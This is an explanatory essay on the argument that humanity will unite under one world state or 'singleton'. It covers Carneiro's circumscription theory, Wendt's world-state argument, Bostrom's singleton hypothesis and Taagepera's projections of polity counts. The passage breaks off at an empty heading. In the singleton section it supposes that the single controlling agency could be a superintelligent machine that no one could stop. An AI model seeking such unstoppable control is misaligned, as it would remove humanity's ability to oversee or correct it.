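# Arguments that a world state or singleton is inevitable

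## The claim that humanity will end under one government

A world government would be a single political authority over all of humanity. None has ever existed. The United Nations comes closest, but it mostly advises and coordinates governments that keep their own armies and make their own laws. People have wanted a world government for centuries. Dante did in the fourteenth century, and after Hiroshima, Albert Einstein and other prominent Americans campaigned for one, which they saw as the only way to prevent a third world war. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, describes how that campaign faded once the Cold War set in and how scholars returned to the idea after the Cold War ended.

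Much of the writing on world government is about whether humanity ought to unite. A few thinkers instead predict that humanity will unite politically, whether or not anyone sets out to bring it about. The best-known modern versions of this prediction come from an anthropologist, a scholar of international relations and a philosopher, and they differ considerably in what they predict.

Robert Carneiro, a curator at the American Museum of Natural History, studied how the first states arose. In his 2005 public lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, he estimated that the number of self-governing groups on Earth had fallen from about half a million in 1500 BC to 193. He then asked where the trend would end and answered, "Clearly, it would be the political unification of the world." He declined to say how this would happen. In an interview printed with the lecture, he called the trend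 towards a world state "irresistible", yet when asked how long it would take, he began his answer with "If it happens". The fairest reading is that he was confident about the direction of the trend but less sure that it would reach a world state.

Alexander Wendt, an international relations theorist then at the University of Chicago, states the claim most boldly in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003). He concludes that "a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence" is bound to emerge, because people and states struggle for recognition as independent subjects with rights, and no arrangement in which states may still choose war can settle that struggle. Kant and Hegel had also argued that history has a direction, but both stopped at a world of many states. Wendt acknowledges in an endnote that an asteroid, a plague or an ecological collapse could prevent a world state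 from forming, so strictly he claims that one is inevitable if nothing from outside disrupts the process.

In his short note *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Nick Bostrom proposed the singleton hypothesis, that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, meaning a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. He thinks the hypothesis is "more likely true than not". His reasons include the historical growth of political units and the technologies that might give one group a decisive lead. Bostrom is much less confident than Wendt, and the outcome he predicts is much broader. "Earth-originating intelligent life" also includes machines and whatever our descendants may become, as well as humans.

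### Polities, anarchy, world states and singletons

A polity is any group that governs itself politically, from an autonomous village to an empire. Most of the half-million polities in Carneiro's estimate were villages that answered to no outside chief or king. In *The Circumscription Theory*, Carneiro describes such villages as the basic building blocks of any larger polity. The Inca empire, with some ten million people, counts as one polity, and so does a Kuikuru village of about 145 in central Brazil, where he began fieldwork in 1953.

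In the study of international relations, anarchy is the absence of any authority above states. It does not mean disorder, since states under anarchy trade, sign treaties and keep alliances for decades. Wendt argues that even if every state promised to defend every other against attack, and kept the promise, the world would still be anarchic, because each state could withdraw its consent and no higher body could compel it to stay.

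A world state would end anarchy. The sociologist Max Weber defined a state by its monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence within a society, and Wendt applies that definition to the whole Earth. This monopoly allows a good deal of decentralisation. National armies could survive and carry out enforcement under contract, and no single person would need to rule, provided that some body could make decisions about violence that bound everyone. Wendt thinks the European Union is not far from meeting the requirements within its region, and that a completed version extended to the globe would be a world state. The Union still leaves defence to its members, which is why, as *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* points out, it could do nothing about Britain's part in the Iraq war. Legitimacy is a stricter requirement than monopoly. The people under a state must regard its rule as right,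 so an empire that holds its subjects down by force alone does not qualify.

Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The agency does not have to be legitimate. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that no one could stop. A singleton could also contain a great variety of people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does.

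Bostrom distinguishes a singleton from a world government with two examples. In the first, one government rules the entire Earth, but there are independent colonies within reach in space. Because those colonies could threaten or defy the government, it is not supreme and there is no singleton. In the second, there is no government above the existing states, but a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another is spreading. Once enough people have adopted it, and followers can tell who is complying and punish those who are not, outsiders do better by joining, and eventually everyone does. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across world society, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton, even though it has no parliament, army or head.

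The definitions also differ in other cases. A dictatorship that ruled the world through fear would be a singleton but not a world state, because it would lack legitimacy. Wendt allows that an outside shock might temporarily break up a world state, so an organisation could meet his definition without meeting Bostrom's, which requires the ability to fend off any threat. Carneiro doesn't define "political unification", but his evidence is a count of polities, so he probably means that the count reaches one.

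| Imagined outcome | One polity on Earth? | World state? | Singleton? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world republic that its citizens accept, secure against every challenge, with no one in space | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same republic, with independent space colonies within reach | Yes | Yes | No |
| A world dictatorship that rests on fear and can crush any revolt | Yes | No | Yes |
| Separate governments, all bound by a self-enforcing moral code | No | No | Yes |

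A successful world conqueror would confirm two of the three predictions, but not Wendt's. Wendt himself says that unless the conqueror came to recognise the conquered as full subjects, they would eventually try to break away and the system would return to anarchy.

### What "inevitable" could mean

An outcome can be inevitable in at least four senses, and strong evidence for one may barely support another.

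Sometimes "inevitable" means only that an observed trend will continue. Carneiro argues this way when he projects the fall from half a million polities to 193 forward to one. So does Bostrom when he traces a progression from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and nation states to international organisations and says that extrapolation points to a singleton. Such a claim needs a reliable count over a long period. It also needs a reason, which the count cannot supply, to think that whatever produced the trend is still present. Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2017), in *Globalization and Political Structure*, report that the number of countries fell from 125 to 54 between 1830 and 1914. A straight line through those two figures reaches a single country in about 1977, but the number instead rose to more than 190. A defender can reply that 84 years is short compared with three and a half millennia.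 *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* argues similarly that decolonisation has partly masked a trend towards fewer and larger polities since the Stone Age. That may be right, but a defender still needs a reason, beyond the trend itself, to trust the long trend over the short one.

In a second sense of the word, a known cause keeps pushing the same way. An explanation would have to name that cause, and Carneiro names war, in which stronger polities absorb weaker ones when the losers have nowhere to flee. The evidence has to show that war produced past mergers, that it still operates among modern states, and that it outpaces whatever pushes the other way. His own account of prehistory illustrates the last requirement. Villages kept growing and splitting, which added polities, and the total fell only because larger units absorbed villages faster than new ones appeared. "Irresistible"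 therefore describes the difference between two rates, and the difference could change sign. He is also somewhat unclear about whether the final unification must come through war. In the lecture he leaves open that states might one day surrender their sovereignty voluntarily, but in the interview he says that societies never do.

The political theorist Daniel Deudney argues that polities have merged whenever advances in weapons made fighting among them suicidal, and that nuclear weapons now create the same pressure worldwide. But he denies that this pressure makes a world government inevitable. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, he thinks states may go on tolerating anarchy, even though it will sooner or later lead to a nuclear war.

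Wendt objects that forecasts based on past regularities assume that the conditions behind them will hold, which nobody can guarantee. He claims instead that the system of states has one stable end state, a world state. The technical term is a fixed-point attractor, a condition towards which a system moves and in which it then settles, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. The marble can reach the bottom by many routes, and may roll uphill for a moment. So Wendt can accept that decolonisation multiplied the number of states, or that a future war might undo decades of cooperation, and still maintain that the system will end in the same place.

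Wendt's theory is hard to disprove because it allows for long reversals. He acknowledges that it is difficult to know an end state before the system reaches it, and lists three kinds of evidence that could bear on it: the long record of political consolidation, the histories of existing states (which ought to show the same logic on a smaller scale) and computer simulations. For the record of consolidation he cites an earlier count by Carneiro, so an error in that count would weaken both men's arguments, though Carneiro's far more. None of the three would be enough on its own. The claim also needs an argument that every alternative outcome is unstable, including the peaceful federation of sovereign states that Kant expected and the permanent balance of power that many realists expect, and a further argument that a world state would not itself break down and start the cycle again. Both arguments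 depend largely on reasoning about what people and states want, which data on past mergers cannot settle.

The last sense comes from probability. If the chance of an event happening each year never drops below some fixed level above zero, the event will almost certainly happen eventually. With an annual chance *p*, the probability that it has happened within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At one per cent a year, this is 63 per cent after a century and more than 99.99 per cent after a thousand years. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* repeats an argument of this form from the novelist Martin Amis, who complained that nuclear deterrence would have to keep working until the sun dies and said that it won't.

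The claim depends on the annual chance of unification not falling too quickly. If that chance is 0.1 per cent in this century and halves in each century after that, the probability that unification ever happens is only about 18 per cent. Another event could also prevent it. If unification has a constant chance of 0.2 per cent a year and human extinction a constant chance of 0.1 per cent, the probability that unification comes first is about two thirds, even over unlimited time. Unification might also happen but not last. For humanity to *end* under one government, unification must be what probability theorists call an absorbing state, one that cannot be left once entered.

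None of the three authors argues quite this way. Bostrom comes closest, because he says "eventually", describes several independent routes to a singleton, and suggests that a singleton, once formed, might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. On this reading, when he says "more likely true than not", he is betting that a singleton will arrive before anything permanently rules one out. Supporting that bet would take evidence about how likely each route is, whether those chances persist, and whether a singleton would be permanent. He discusses these points but gives no estimates, which may be why he claims so little.

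### How long it might take

The three also differ widely on timing. Wendt guessed in 2003 that a world state would emerge within 100 years, though he added that his argument did not depend on the date. Carneiro spoke of hundreds of years, maybe thousands, which he considered rapid compared with two million years of human culture. Bostrom gives no date.

If the world is still divided in 2103, Wendt will have guessed wrong about the timing, but that won't refute his theory or the other two predictions. Waiting is not a practical way to test any of them. The longer horizons also make it less clear what would fulfil the predictions. Over a thousand years people may well settle beyond the Earth, and Carneiro's count of polities could then fall to one on this planet while new ones multiplied elsewhere.

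## How war turned villages into states, according to Carneiro

Carneiro's prediction of a united world extends his explanation of how the first states arose, which anthropologists call circumscription theory. He published the theory in *Science* in 1970 and was still revising it in 2012. Unlike the falling count of polities, the theory offers a cause that might still be operating.

When Carneiro began his fieldwork in Brazil, the usual view was that farming led to states more or less automatically, because surplus food supported potters, metalworkers and priests. But the Kuikuru, whose manioc fields produced more per unit of land or labour than Inca farms did, lived in one independent village, while the Incas ruled millions. Carneiro concluded that a state needed something in addition to farming. War alone could not explain the difference, because Amazonian villages fought one another too.

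### Amazonia and the coast of Peru

Carneiro concluded that the effect of war depended on whether the losers could leave. In Amazonia, a growing village would split, and some of its people would clear another patch of forest. Villagers who lost a war could also move somewhere safer and live about as well as before, because manioc grows almost anywhere in the forest. War therefore spread the villages out and left them independent.

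On the coast of Peru, several dozen short rivers run from the Andes to the Pacific through what is probably the driest desert in the world. Each valley has a strip of fertile land, with desert on both sides, mountains at one end and the sea at the other. At first, defeated villages there also fled. Once villages had filled the good land, a defeated village had nowhere to go, so it submitted to the victor. Several villages under the permanent control of one chief formed a new kind of polity, a chiefdom. Chiefdoms then fought each other over land until, in some of the valleys, a single kingdom ruled from the mountains to the sea.

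Carneiro found similar barriers around the Nile, the Indus, the Valley of Mexico and other places where early states arose. Crete had a state by about 2000 BC, when mainland Europe had none, and he attributes this to its being an island small enough for one ruler to unite and large enough to support a complex society. Comparing Egypt with Mesopotamia supports his theory only in part. The desert confines the Nile more sharply than it does the Tigris and Euphrates, and Egypt united earlier and stayed united longer, as Carneiro would expect. But he also reports that chiefdoms seem to have appeared first in Mesopotamia, which conflicts with the idea that tighter barriers speed up every stage.

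### How chiefdoms broke apart, and how Powhatan held his together

The simplest chiefdoms were small. Futuna, in Polynesia, had about ten villages. When one chiefdom conquered another, the two formed what Carneiro calls a compound chiefdom, with another layer of authority above the local chiefs. The victor usually left those chiefs in office because replacing them was inconvenient. The chiefs had submitted only because they had lost, and they watched for a chance to break away.

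Coosa, in what is now northern Georgia, was one of the largest chiefdoms in the American Southeast. When Spaniards visited in the sixteenth century, one of its subject chiefdoms had stopped paying tribute and broken away. Coosa's ruler sent a force to punish the rebels and invited the Spaniards to help, which they did.

Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in coastal Virginia when the English arrived, solved this problem by replacing the local chiefs with his relatives. He had many brothers, half-brothers and sons to choose from because he and his father had each taken many wives, as powerful chiefs did. Carneiro calls the result a consolidated chiefdom. He says little about how such a chiefdom became a state, except that specialists multiplied and eventually formed permanent departments, such as the Egyptian ministries of war and agriculture. He defines a state as a central government that rules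 many communities and can conscript, tax and enforce laws. He rejects Weber's definition, which Wendt relies on, because some Anglo-Saxon kingdoms let people take the law into their own hands.

Coosa's trouble was common. In *Answers to Critiques*, a set of replies to 22 commentaries, Carneiro (2012) concedes that chiefdoms and states broke up at least as often as they consolidated. He leaves the study of break-ups to others, which is a serious gap in a theory meant to support a forecast, because the trend depends on break-ups as well as mergers. Some places neither consolidated nor broke up. The Cauca Valley in Colombia held about eighty chiefdoms when the Spaniards arrived, and archaeological evidence suggests that chiefdoms had existed there for about a thousand years. According to the Spanish chroniclers, these chiefdoms fought mainly for revenge.

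### Two additions to the theory

The Maya and the Olmec of Mexico and Guatemala built large polities where no desert or sea trapped the losers of wars. Carneiro added two conditions to explain these cases. Resource concentration means that one area offers much more food than its surroundings, so people crowd into it. The banks of the Amazon, for example, had fish, turtles and manatees, and soil that the floods renewed every year. Social circumscription means that neighbouring groups block a defeated group's escape. A defeated village on the riverbank could not retreat inland, because other villages already occupied that land. Chiefdoms formed along the Amazon but not in the forest away from it.

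Neighbouring villages confine people less completely than a desert does, because a few villages near the edge can move out between the others. This eases the pressure and delays conquest. Carneiro uses this to explain why states arose later in western Europe and the Congo than in Egypt. By 2012 he had concluded that war was essential to the process, while natural barriers accelerate it but are "not absolutely essential to it". Feinman (2012), in *Circumscription Theory and Political Change*, observed that circumscription had lost importance relative to resource concentration, and *Population, Coercion and State Formation* (2012) describes the revised theory as closer to a "concentration model".

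It is debatable whether this counts as progress. Rozov (2012), in *The Circumscription Theory by Robert Carneiro in the Socio-Ontological and Macrosociological Context*, thinks it does. He cites the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that scientists may reasonably amend a theory to deal with an anomaly if the amended version leads to new discoveries. There is some evidence of such discoveries. In 1970 Carneiro knew little about China and treated its early state as an oddity. Jianping Yi, one of the commentators in 2012, later compared Chinese regions by how enclosed they were. He found that the more enclosed regions went through the whole sequence from village to state, while the most open ones got no further than chiefdoms. Carneiro did not know of this pattern when he built the theory.

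His claim about war is much harder to refute. Critics objected that Egypt showed no sign of overpopulation before its first states. Carneiro suggested that empty buffer zones between warring chiefdoms might have misled the archaeologists, then added that if the archaeologists were right, something other than population must have caused the wars. He also wrote that the theory could "readily" absorb any newly found cause of war. The archaeologist Jonathan Haas found no trace of war at Caral, a chiefdom on the Peruvian coast about four thousand years ago. Carneiro replied that the evidence might have eroded, been buried under sand, or disappeared when the inhabitants no longer needed their fortifications.

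Carneiro admitted that one exception would damage a theory that claims to cover every case, and that critics could cite Caral as an exception until he proved otherwise. He also raised a difficult case himself, the Apa Tani valley in north-eastern India, which is ringed by mountains and densely populated but has no recorded chiefdom. He suggested that one might have formed there and later collapsed, but called this a "hopeful speculation". The additions rescue the claim that enclosed places form states faster, which researchers can test. They don't do the same for the claim that war lies behind every state, because a defender can usually suppose that the evidence for an ancient war has vanished. The forecast of a world state depends mostly on the claim about war.

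### What villages fought for

For the theory to work, victors must want to rule the people they defeat. Zinkina, Korotayev and Andreev (2016), in *Circumscription Theory of the Origins of the State*, doubted that villages wanted this. They sorted 166 societies, drawn from databases compiled from ethnographic records, by the number of levels of government above the village. An independent village has none, a simple chiefdom has one, and states usually have three or more. They also checked what each society fought for. The table shows the percentage of societies at each level that had each aim, though a society could have several.

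| Levels above the village | Societies | Subjugating people or territory | Taking fields, pasture or hunting grounds | Plunder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 1% | 18% | 58% |
| 1 | 43 | 12% | 44% | 72% |
| 2 | 22 | 41% | 36% | 86% |
| 3 | 18 | 61% | 39% | 44% |
| 4 | 11 | 82% | 27% | 27% |

Only one of the 72 societies of independent villages fought to subjugate anyone. Most raided for plunder, and those that wanted land generally killed the occupants or drove them away. Zinkina and colleagues conclude that wars of conquest are more a result of state formation than a cause of it. They also point to the New Guinea Highlands, where people farmed for five or six thousand years without forming chiefdoms, even though they were crowded and hemmed in by natural barriers and hostile neighbours.

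However, the table records each society at only one point in time, so it cannot show whether conquest or chiefdoms came first. A village that conquered its neighbours would have become a chiefdom and moved to the second row, so the first row would contain few conquerors even if Carneiro were right. The second row is a bigger problem for him, because if conquest created the simple chiefdoms, it is odd that only five of the 43 still practised it. New Guinea is even harder to reconcile with his theory.

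Carneiro had already dropped conquest from the first step. In his later version, threatened villages form an alliance and choose a war leader, who has the power of life and death over their warriors while the fighting lasts. At first he gives up this power when peace returns. As wars become more frequent, he holds it for longer, gathers a following of loyal fighters, and one day refuses to step down, so the villages lose their independence to their own commander. Carneiro based this partly on evidence about peoples of northern Venezuela and Guyana who were almost constantly at war in the sixteenth century. A man there had to pass tests to become a village chief, such as drinking a gourd of hot pepper juice or lying in a hammock full of stinging ants.

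Zinkina and colleagues find this version plausible but argue that it works just as well without circumscription. That goes a little too far, because a shortage of land could explain why the wars became so frequent, and villagers may have put up with the new ruler because they had nowhere to escape to. In their results, conquest still plays a large part in the growth of existing states, and the forecast is about existing states.

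### Larger groups win, or full regions merge

Turchin and Gavrilets (2009), in *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies*, also treat war as the main cause of large polities, but they don't require the losers to be trapped. They rely on multilevel selection, an idea from evolutionary biology. Selfish members do better within a group than those who make sacrifices for the rest, but groups with more self-sacrificing members tend to win contests with other groups. Intense war strengthens this second effect and favours groups that are united, well organised and, above all, large.

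A person can keep track of about 150 relationships, which limits the size of any group that depends on everyone knowing everyone else. Turchin and Gavrilets think people got past this limit in two ways. Shared dialects, dress and religions let strangers recognise one another as members of the same group. Hierarchy let each leader deal with only one superior and a handful of subordinates, and a polity could grow by adding a level on top. In six historical empires, each unit had an average of about eight units directly below it.

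Turchin and Gavrilets tested the logic with a computer simulation of a map of villages, in which subordinate villages give a fixed share of their resources to the one above. Each simulated year, the chief village of every polity decides whether to attack its weakest neighbour, and the villages directly beneath it decide whether to break away, which they do if they expect to defeat the army sent to recover them. When war was rare, polities grew to two or three levels and collapsed back into single villages. When war was intense, they reached six levels or more and occasionally took over much of the map, but these larger polities broke up too. They describe no run in which one polity took the whole map and kept it.

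Nobody has measured how intense war was throughout history, so as a proxy they used the frontiers between farmers and steppe nomads, where the fighting was exceptionally brutal. Of 65 states that covered more than a million square kilometres at their peak before 1800, over 90 per cent lay in or beside the dry belt that runs from the Sahara to the Gobi. Dynasties from the north carried out 13 of China's 14 unifications. Horses and open ground could explain part of this pattern, since they make distant conquests easier whether or not war is especially intense. Even so, the pattern counts against circumscription, because the largest empires grew up next to the steppe, where the defeated could ride away. Carneiro admitted he had given central Asia "a wide berth" largely for this reason.

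Widdowson's *Fission, Fusion and Quantisation in Global Political Evolution* leaves open how polities merge. In his model, which he calls a sketch, villages split and spread until they fill a region. Further population growth causes conflict over resources, and groups of villages fuse into chiefdoms. Fusion relieves the conflict because a larger polity can support specialists, roads and a standing army, and so feed more people from the same land. The chiefdoms multiply until they too fill the region, then fuse into states. If the same number of units, *N*, joins each time, the sizes of polities follow the ratio 1 : *N* : *N*² : *N*³. With villages of 500 people and *N* equal to ten, a chiefdom would have 5,000 people, a simple state 50,000 and a complex state 500,000.

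Widdowson builds on the anthropologist Robert Graber, who proposed that once a region has no empty land, any rise in population density brings an equal and opposite fall in the number of societies. Neither account requires conquest, so the findings of Zinkina and colleagues don't refute them. Recent history fits them less well, because since 1914 the world's population has more than quadrupled, on a planet with almost no unclaimed land, while the number of countries has more than tripled. Widdowson acknowledges in a note that many modern countries began by splitting from larger ones. A defender could say that the next round of fusion is late, but the model doesn't specify when it should have happened.

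### Conquest among the largest powers

Carneiro's condition now holds everywhere. Apart from Antarctica, the Earth has no empty land where a defeated people could start again. This alone does not guarantee that the planet will unite as a Peruvian valley did. The states of Europe have had no empty land to retreat to for many centuries, and they did not merge into one. Circumscription prevents the losers of a war from moving away, but unification by conquest also requires one state to defeat the others.

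Carneiro insists more firmly than most that polities of every size "never willingly surrender their sovereignty". The closest he comes to allowing an exception is surrender under threat. The Incas tried persuasion before force, and small neighbours often gave in, knowing that an Inca army stood ready. When a critic offered the United Nations as an example of polities joining together peacefully, Carneiro answered that it had little bearing on how earlier states formed and asked how many wars it had averted. On this view, many small conquests would reduce the number of states, but a single state could form only if some power defeated all the others, including the strongest, or frightened them into submission.

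If such a conquest would now bring losses that no government would accept, as nuclear weapons and the rarity of conquest since 1945 both suggest, then Carneiro's premises imply that the world will stay divided for as long as that remains true. His account of ancient Greece shows what this could look like. The terrain made it fairly easy to unite a single valley and hard to conquer the next one, so for centuries the Greek cities formed shifting alliances to keep a balance of power. Outside powers, first Macedon and later Rome, ended the cities' independence, but the Earth has no outside power that could do the same to its states.

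A defender of the forecast could respond in two ways. The first is to give up the premise about sovereignty and say that states may eventually unite by consent, a possibility Carneiro himself left open in his lecture. But the long record of villages and chiefdoms would then give the forecast much less support, because he reads it as a record of coercion. The second is to argue that conquest could become easy again. A power with a large enough lead might not need to fight at all, as the Incas often did not. That is possible, but the forecast would then depend on future technology, and prehistory offers little guidance about that. Kurtz (2012), in *State Origins*, thinks the theory works best for the very first states, and a world state would be about as different from those as a polity can be.

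Turchin and Gavrilets doubt that a world state would last even if someone created one. In their account, people have always united against somebody else, and a government of all humanity would have nobody left to unite against, so they expect it to split quickly. They cite the European Union, which they thought had lost some of its cohesion once the Soviet threat disappeared. They were writing in 2009, during a financial crisis. Britain has since left, but the rest of the Union has held together without a Soviet Union to fear. Powhatan's remedy, putting loyal men in charge of the parts, did not depend on an enemy either. Turchin and Gavrilets allow that people may find some other basis for cooperation on that scale, but they would not expect the past growth of states to produce it automatically.

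## Counting independent polities and projecting the count to one

Carneiro's forecast depends on counts of independent polities as well as on war, and the early counts are guesses because nobody kept records of villages at the time. He published two conflicting versions. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, reports the 1978 version, which Wendt also cites. In that version, the number of polities rose with the world's population from fewer than 200,000 around 9000 BC to a peak of 600,000 around 1000 BC. In the 2005 lecture, Carneiro put the peak at about half a million in 1500 BC. He was speaking without notes and introduced the figure with "I once estimated", so he may have misremembered. He did not explain how he had reached it.

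Rein Taagepera, a political scientist who had been measuring empires on maps since the 1960s, estimated the number of polities in about 3200 BC, just before the first states. He assumed a world population of around 14 million, with hunters, families and villages each controlling an average of 100 square kilometres, an area a person could cross on foot in about two hours. The Earth's dry land would hold 1.3 million such groups, with about ten people in each. If the average group had 100 people and 1,000 square kilometres, which he thought excessive, the figure would be nearer 100,000. The estimate can thus vary by a factor of ten, depending largely on whether an independent family counts as a polity. Taagepera settled on a figure close to a million, while Carneiro's 1978 count was still below 600,000 at that date.

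### From a count to a date

Using two counts to estimate when the number of polities will reach one requires an assumption about how the number falls over time. The usual assumption is that it falls at a constant percentage rate, so that it takes as long to drop from 100,000 to 50,000 as from 100 to 50. Taagepera defends this as the simplest assumption when there is no theoretical reason for the rate to change.

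If *T* years separate an early count *N*₀ from a later count *N*₁, the halving time is *T* ÷ log₂(*N*₀/*N*₁), and the count reaches one after another log₂(*N*₁) halvings. The figures in Carneiro's lecture give 11.3 halvings in 3,504 years, or one every 309 years. Going from 193 to one takes another 7.6 halvings, so at that rate the count would reach one near AD 4350. The table repeats the calculation with other figures.

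| Early count | Later count | Halving time | Count reaches one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 in 1500 BC | 193 in 2005 | 309 years | about 4350 |
| 600,000 in 1000 BC | 200 in 2005 | 260 years | about 3990 |
| 50,000 in 1500 BC | 193 in 2005 | 437 years | about 5320 |
| 5 million in 1500 BC | 193 in 2005 | 239 years | about 3820 |
| 125 in 1830 | 54 in 1914 | 69 years | about 2310 |
| 54 in 1914 | 193 in 2005 | none, the count rises | never |

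Carneiro's two versions of the projection give dates for unification that are 360 years apart. Raising his early estimate of half a million polities tenfold would make the date about 500 years earlier, because the fall to 193 would be steeper, while lowering it tenfold would make the date almost 1,000 years later.

The choice of period matters more than the starting estimate. A curve fitted to the numbers of countries that Gancia and colleagues reported for 1830 and 1914 gives a world state about four centuries after 1914. A curve fitted to the period from 1914 to 2005 gives a growing number of states. The shape of the curve matters too. Carneiro's count fell by an average of 143 polities a year between 1500 BC and 2005, and a straight line at that rate would have reached one in 2006.

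Carneiro once gave a much earlier date than these long-run calculations. According to Chase-Dunn (1990), in *World State Formation*, he extended the trend of the last two thousand years and concluded in 1978 that a world state would almost certainly form within the next millennium, most probably by about 2300. To fall from 200 in 1978 to one in 2300, the count would have to halve every 42 years. That rate cannot have held for long, because projecting it backwards gives more polities than people by about AD 1100, so his curve must have become steeper over time. That would fit his view of how the process began. Carneiro (1977), in *A Theory of the Origin of the State*, wrote that once villages started to combine, around 5000 BC, they did so "at a progressively faster pace". He returned to the political unification of the world in a 2004 paper, described in its subtitle as only "some speculations"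 about whether, when and how it would happen. A year later he told an interviewer that it would take hundreds of years, maybe thousands.

Other forecasters measured territory, which is better documented than villages are. In 1945, Hart pioneered the method of measuring areas on historical maps and plotted the record sizes of land empires. In 1973, Marano assumed that the area of the largest empire grows exponentially and calculated that it would cover all the Earth's dry land by about 3500. In earlier work, Taagepera had fitted the same kind of data with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off as it approaches a ceiling, in this case the total land area. On that curve the largest state never quite covers the Earth, and he expected no stable, nearly worldwide empire for at least a thousand years.

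Naroll had been bolder in 1967, when he put the chance of a world state by 2200 at 50 per cent. In his study of historical empires, he assumed that there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union. Taagepera remarks that someone could have said the same about the British Empire seventy years earlier. Naroll's assumption failed after 24 years, when the Soviet Union, which covered 22.3 million square kilometres, broke up and left Russia as the largest country, with 17.1 million.

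### Giving large states more weight

A plain count of polities gives Tuvalu and China equal weight. Taagepera replaced it with the effective number, a measure he had helped to devise for comparing party systems. The effective number is one divided by the sum of the squares of each polity's share of the total. If four polities hold 50, 30, 10 and 10 per cent of the land, the squares are 0.25, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.36. One divided by 0.36 is about 2.8, so land is about as concentrated as it would be if 2.8 polities of equal size shared it.

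This measure suits ancient history because small polities hardly affect it, and for most of the past five thousand years historians know the approximate borders of the great empires but very little about everyone else. In the example, a historian who knew only about the two largest polities could still place the effective number between 2.6, if a single polity held the remaining 20 per cent, and 2.9, if countless tiny ones did.

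Taagepera measured areas from the coloured patches in historical atlases, so in practice a polity was anything with its own colour in the atlases. For population, he relied mostly on published historical estimates, combined with what he knew of each state's borders. He compared every empire with all the dry land on Earth except Antarctica, even for periods when the Americas had no contact with the other continents. He argued that the exponential curve would fit poorly if it were badly wrong to treat the Earth as one system. That defence is weak, because regions that developed separately could still add up to a fairly smooth curve.

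By area, he found that the effective number fell from close to a million before the first states to 24 in 1995. By population, it fell from about a thousand to 15. With *t* as the year AD, the curves that fit best are:

- by area, *N* = 1300e^(−0.0019*t*), which halves about every 365 years
- by population, *N* = 31e^(−0.0008*t*), which halves about every 870 years

The area curve fits considerably better, with an r² of 0.90 against 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

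Taagepera later revised these projections with the political scientist Miroslav Nemčok in the book *More People, Fewer States*. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) updated the dates for the effective numbers. *How Top States Have Become Larger* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) projected the shares of land and people held by the top state alone.

| What the curve follows | Single world state, 1997 | Single world state, 2024 |
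|---|---|---|
| Effective number by area | 3800 | 3700 |
| Effective number by population | 4300 | 5000 |
| Largest state's share of land | – | 4400 |
| Most populous state's share of people | – | 5300 |
| Combined | 3980 | 4600 |

The combined date moved back by about 620 years between publications 27 years apart. Part of the change comes from adding the curves for the top states, but the date for the effective number by population also moved back by 700 years. Taagepera and Nemčok warn that "projections are not predictions", and point out that the number and size of states have often changed greatly within a hundred years. They are more confident about the near future, and consider a world state highly unlikely much before 3000.

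The effective number of polities by area ranged up to ten times above or below the line fitted in 1997, so the projected date is uncertain. A line ten times lower reaches one around 2600, and a line ten times higher reaches it around 5000. Taagepera concluded that even a short-lived world state was highly unlikely within six centuries. He thought two equal states might briefly share the world by 2200, but he put the chance of this at 50 percent only by 3400.

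### Where the fit is poor

Measured by population, the effective number of polities stopped its long decline around AD 100, when it was about 5 and Han China and Rome were both near their height. It reached 5 again after 1800 and had risen to 15 by 1995, when the fitted curve would give about 6. Almost all of the downward slope therefore comes from the first three thousand years, and a forecast based only on the period since AD 100 would give no date for a single polity.

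China accounts for much of this pattern. Its present territory held about 35 per cent of humanity in AD 200 and 37 per cent in 1800, but only 21 per cent in 1995, its lowest share in at least 1,300 years. As populations elsewhere grew faster, the effective number could rise without any state breaking up, so the measure is still useful but here partly reflects differences in birth rates.

Taagepera himself raises a different problem with the area figures, which is that record-breaking empires often owed their size to land where hardly anyone lived. Sargon of Akkad claimed the desert between Mesopotamia and Syria, the Mongols took the steppe, and the British Empire included the Australian desert and the Canadian tundra. States have since divided up all such land outside Antarctica. Taagepera writes that any further record "will have to come from someone else's hide". A curve fitted to the period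 when empires could grow by annexing nearly empty land may therefore be a poor guide to future growth.

Taagepera also proposed a law connecting the two measures. Large states tend to form where people already live, so population should be more concentrated than land, and the effective number by population should lie between one and the effective number by area. With no other information, he took the geometric mean of those limits, which is the square root of the area figure. An advantage of the law is that both numbers reach one in the same year, as they must in reality, since a state that rules all the land also rules all the people. His separately fitted curves don't do this, and cross when both are at about two. He obtained the combined date of 3980 by adjusting them slightly to fit the law.

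Taking the geometric mean is a way of guessing when information is missing, so the law needs support from data. It fits the world before the first states exactly, since the square root of a million is a thousand, but both figures are very rough. The figures for 1995 are good, and there the law predicts an effective number by population of 4.9, the square root of the 24 by area, when the actual number was 15. Around AD 100 the law errs in the opposite direction. An effective number of 5 by population implies about 25 by area, but even the Mongol Empire, more than a thousand years later, only brought the number by area down to about 30. Taagepera and Nemčok describe the law as an average tendency with a wide zone of variation around it. That description is fair, but the law adds little to a forecast when its estimate for 1995 is off by a factor of three.

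A version for individual states fits better. Taagepera and Nemčok find that the most populous state's share of the world's people tends to be the square root of its share of the land. China had about 7 per cent of the land in 1995, which gives 27 per cent of the people, not far from the actual 21. They exclude states that have the most land but not the most people, such as the Islamic Caliphate around AD 800, which had far more land than Tang China but about two thirds as many people.

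### Jumps in size and the speed of messages

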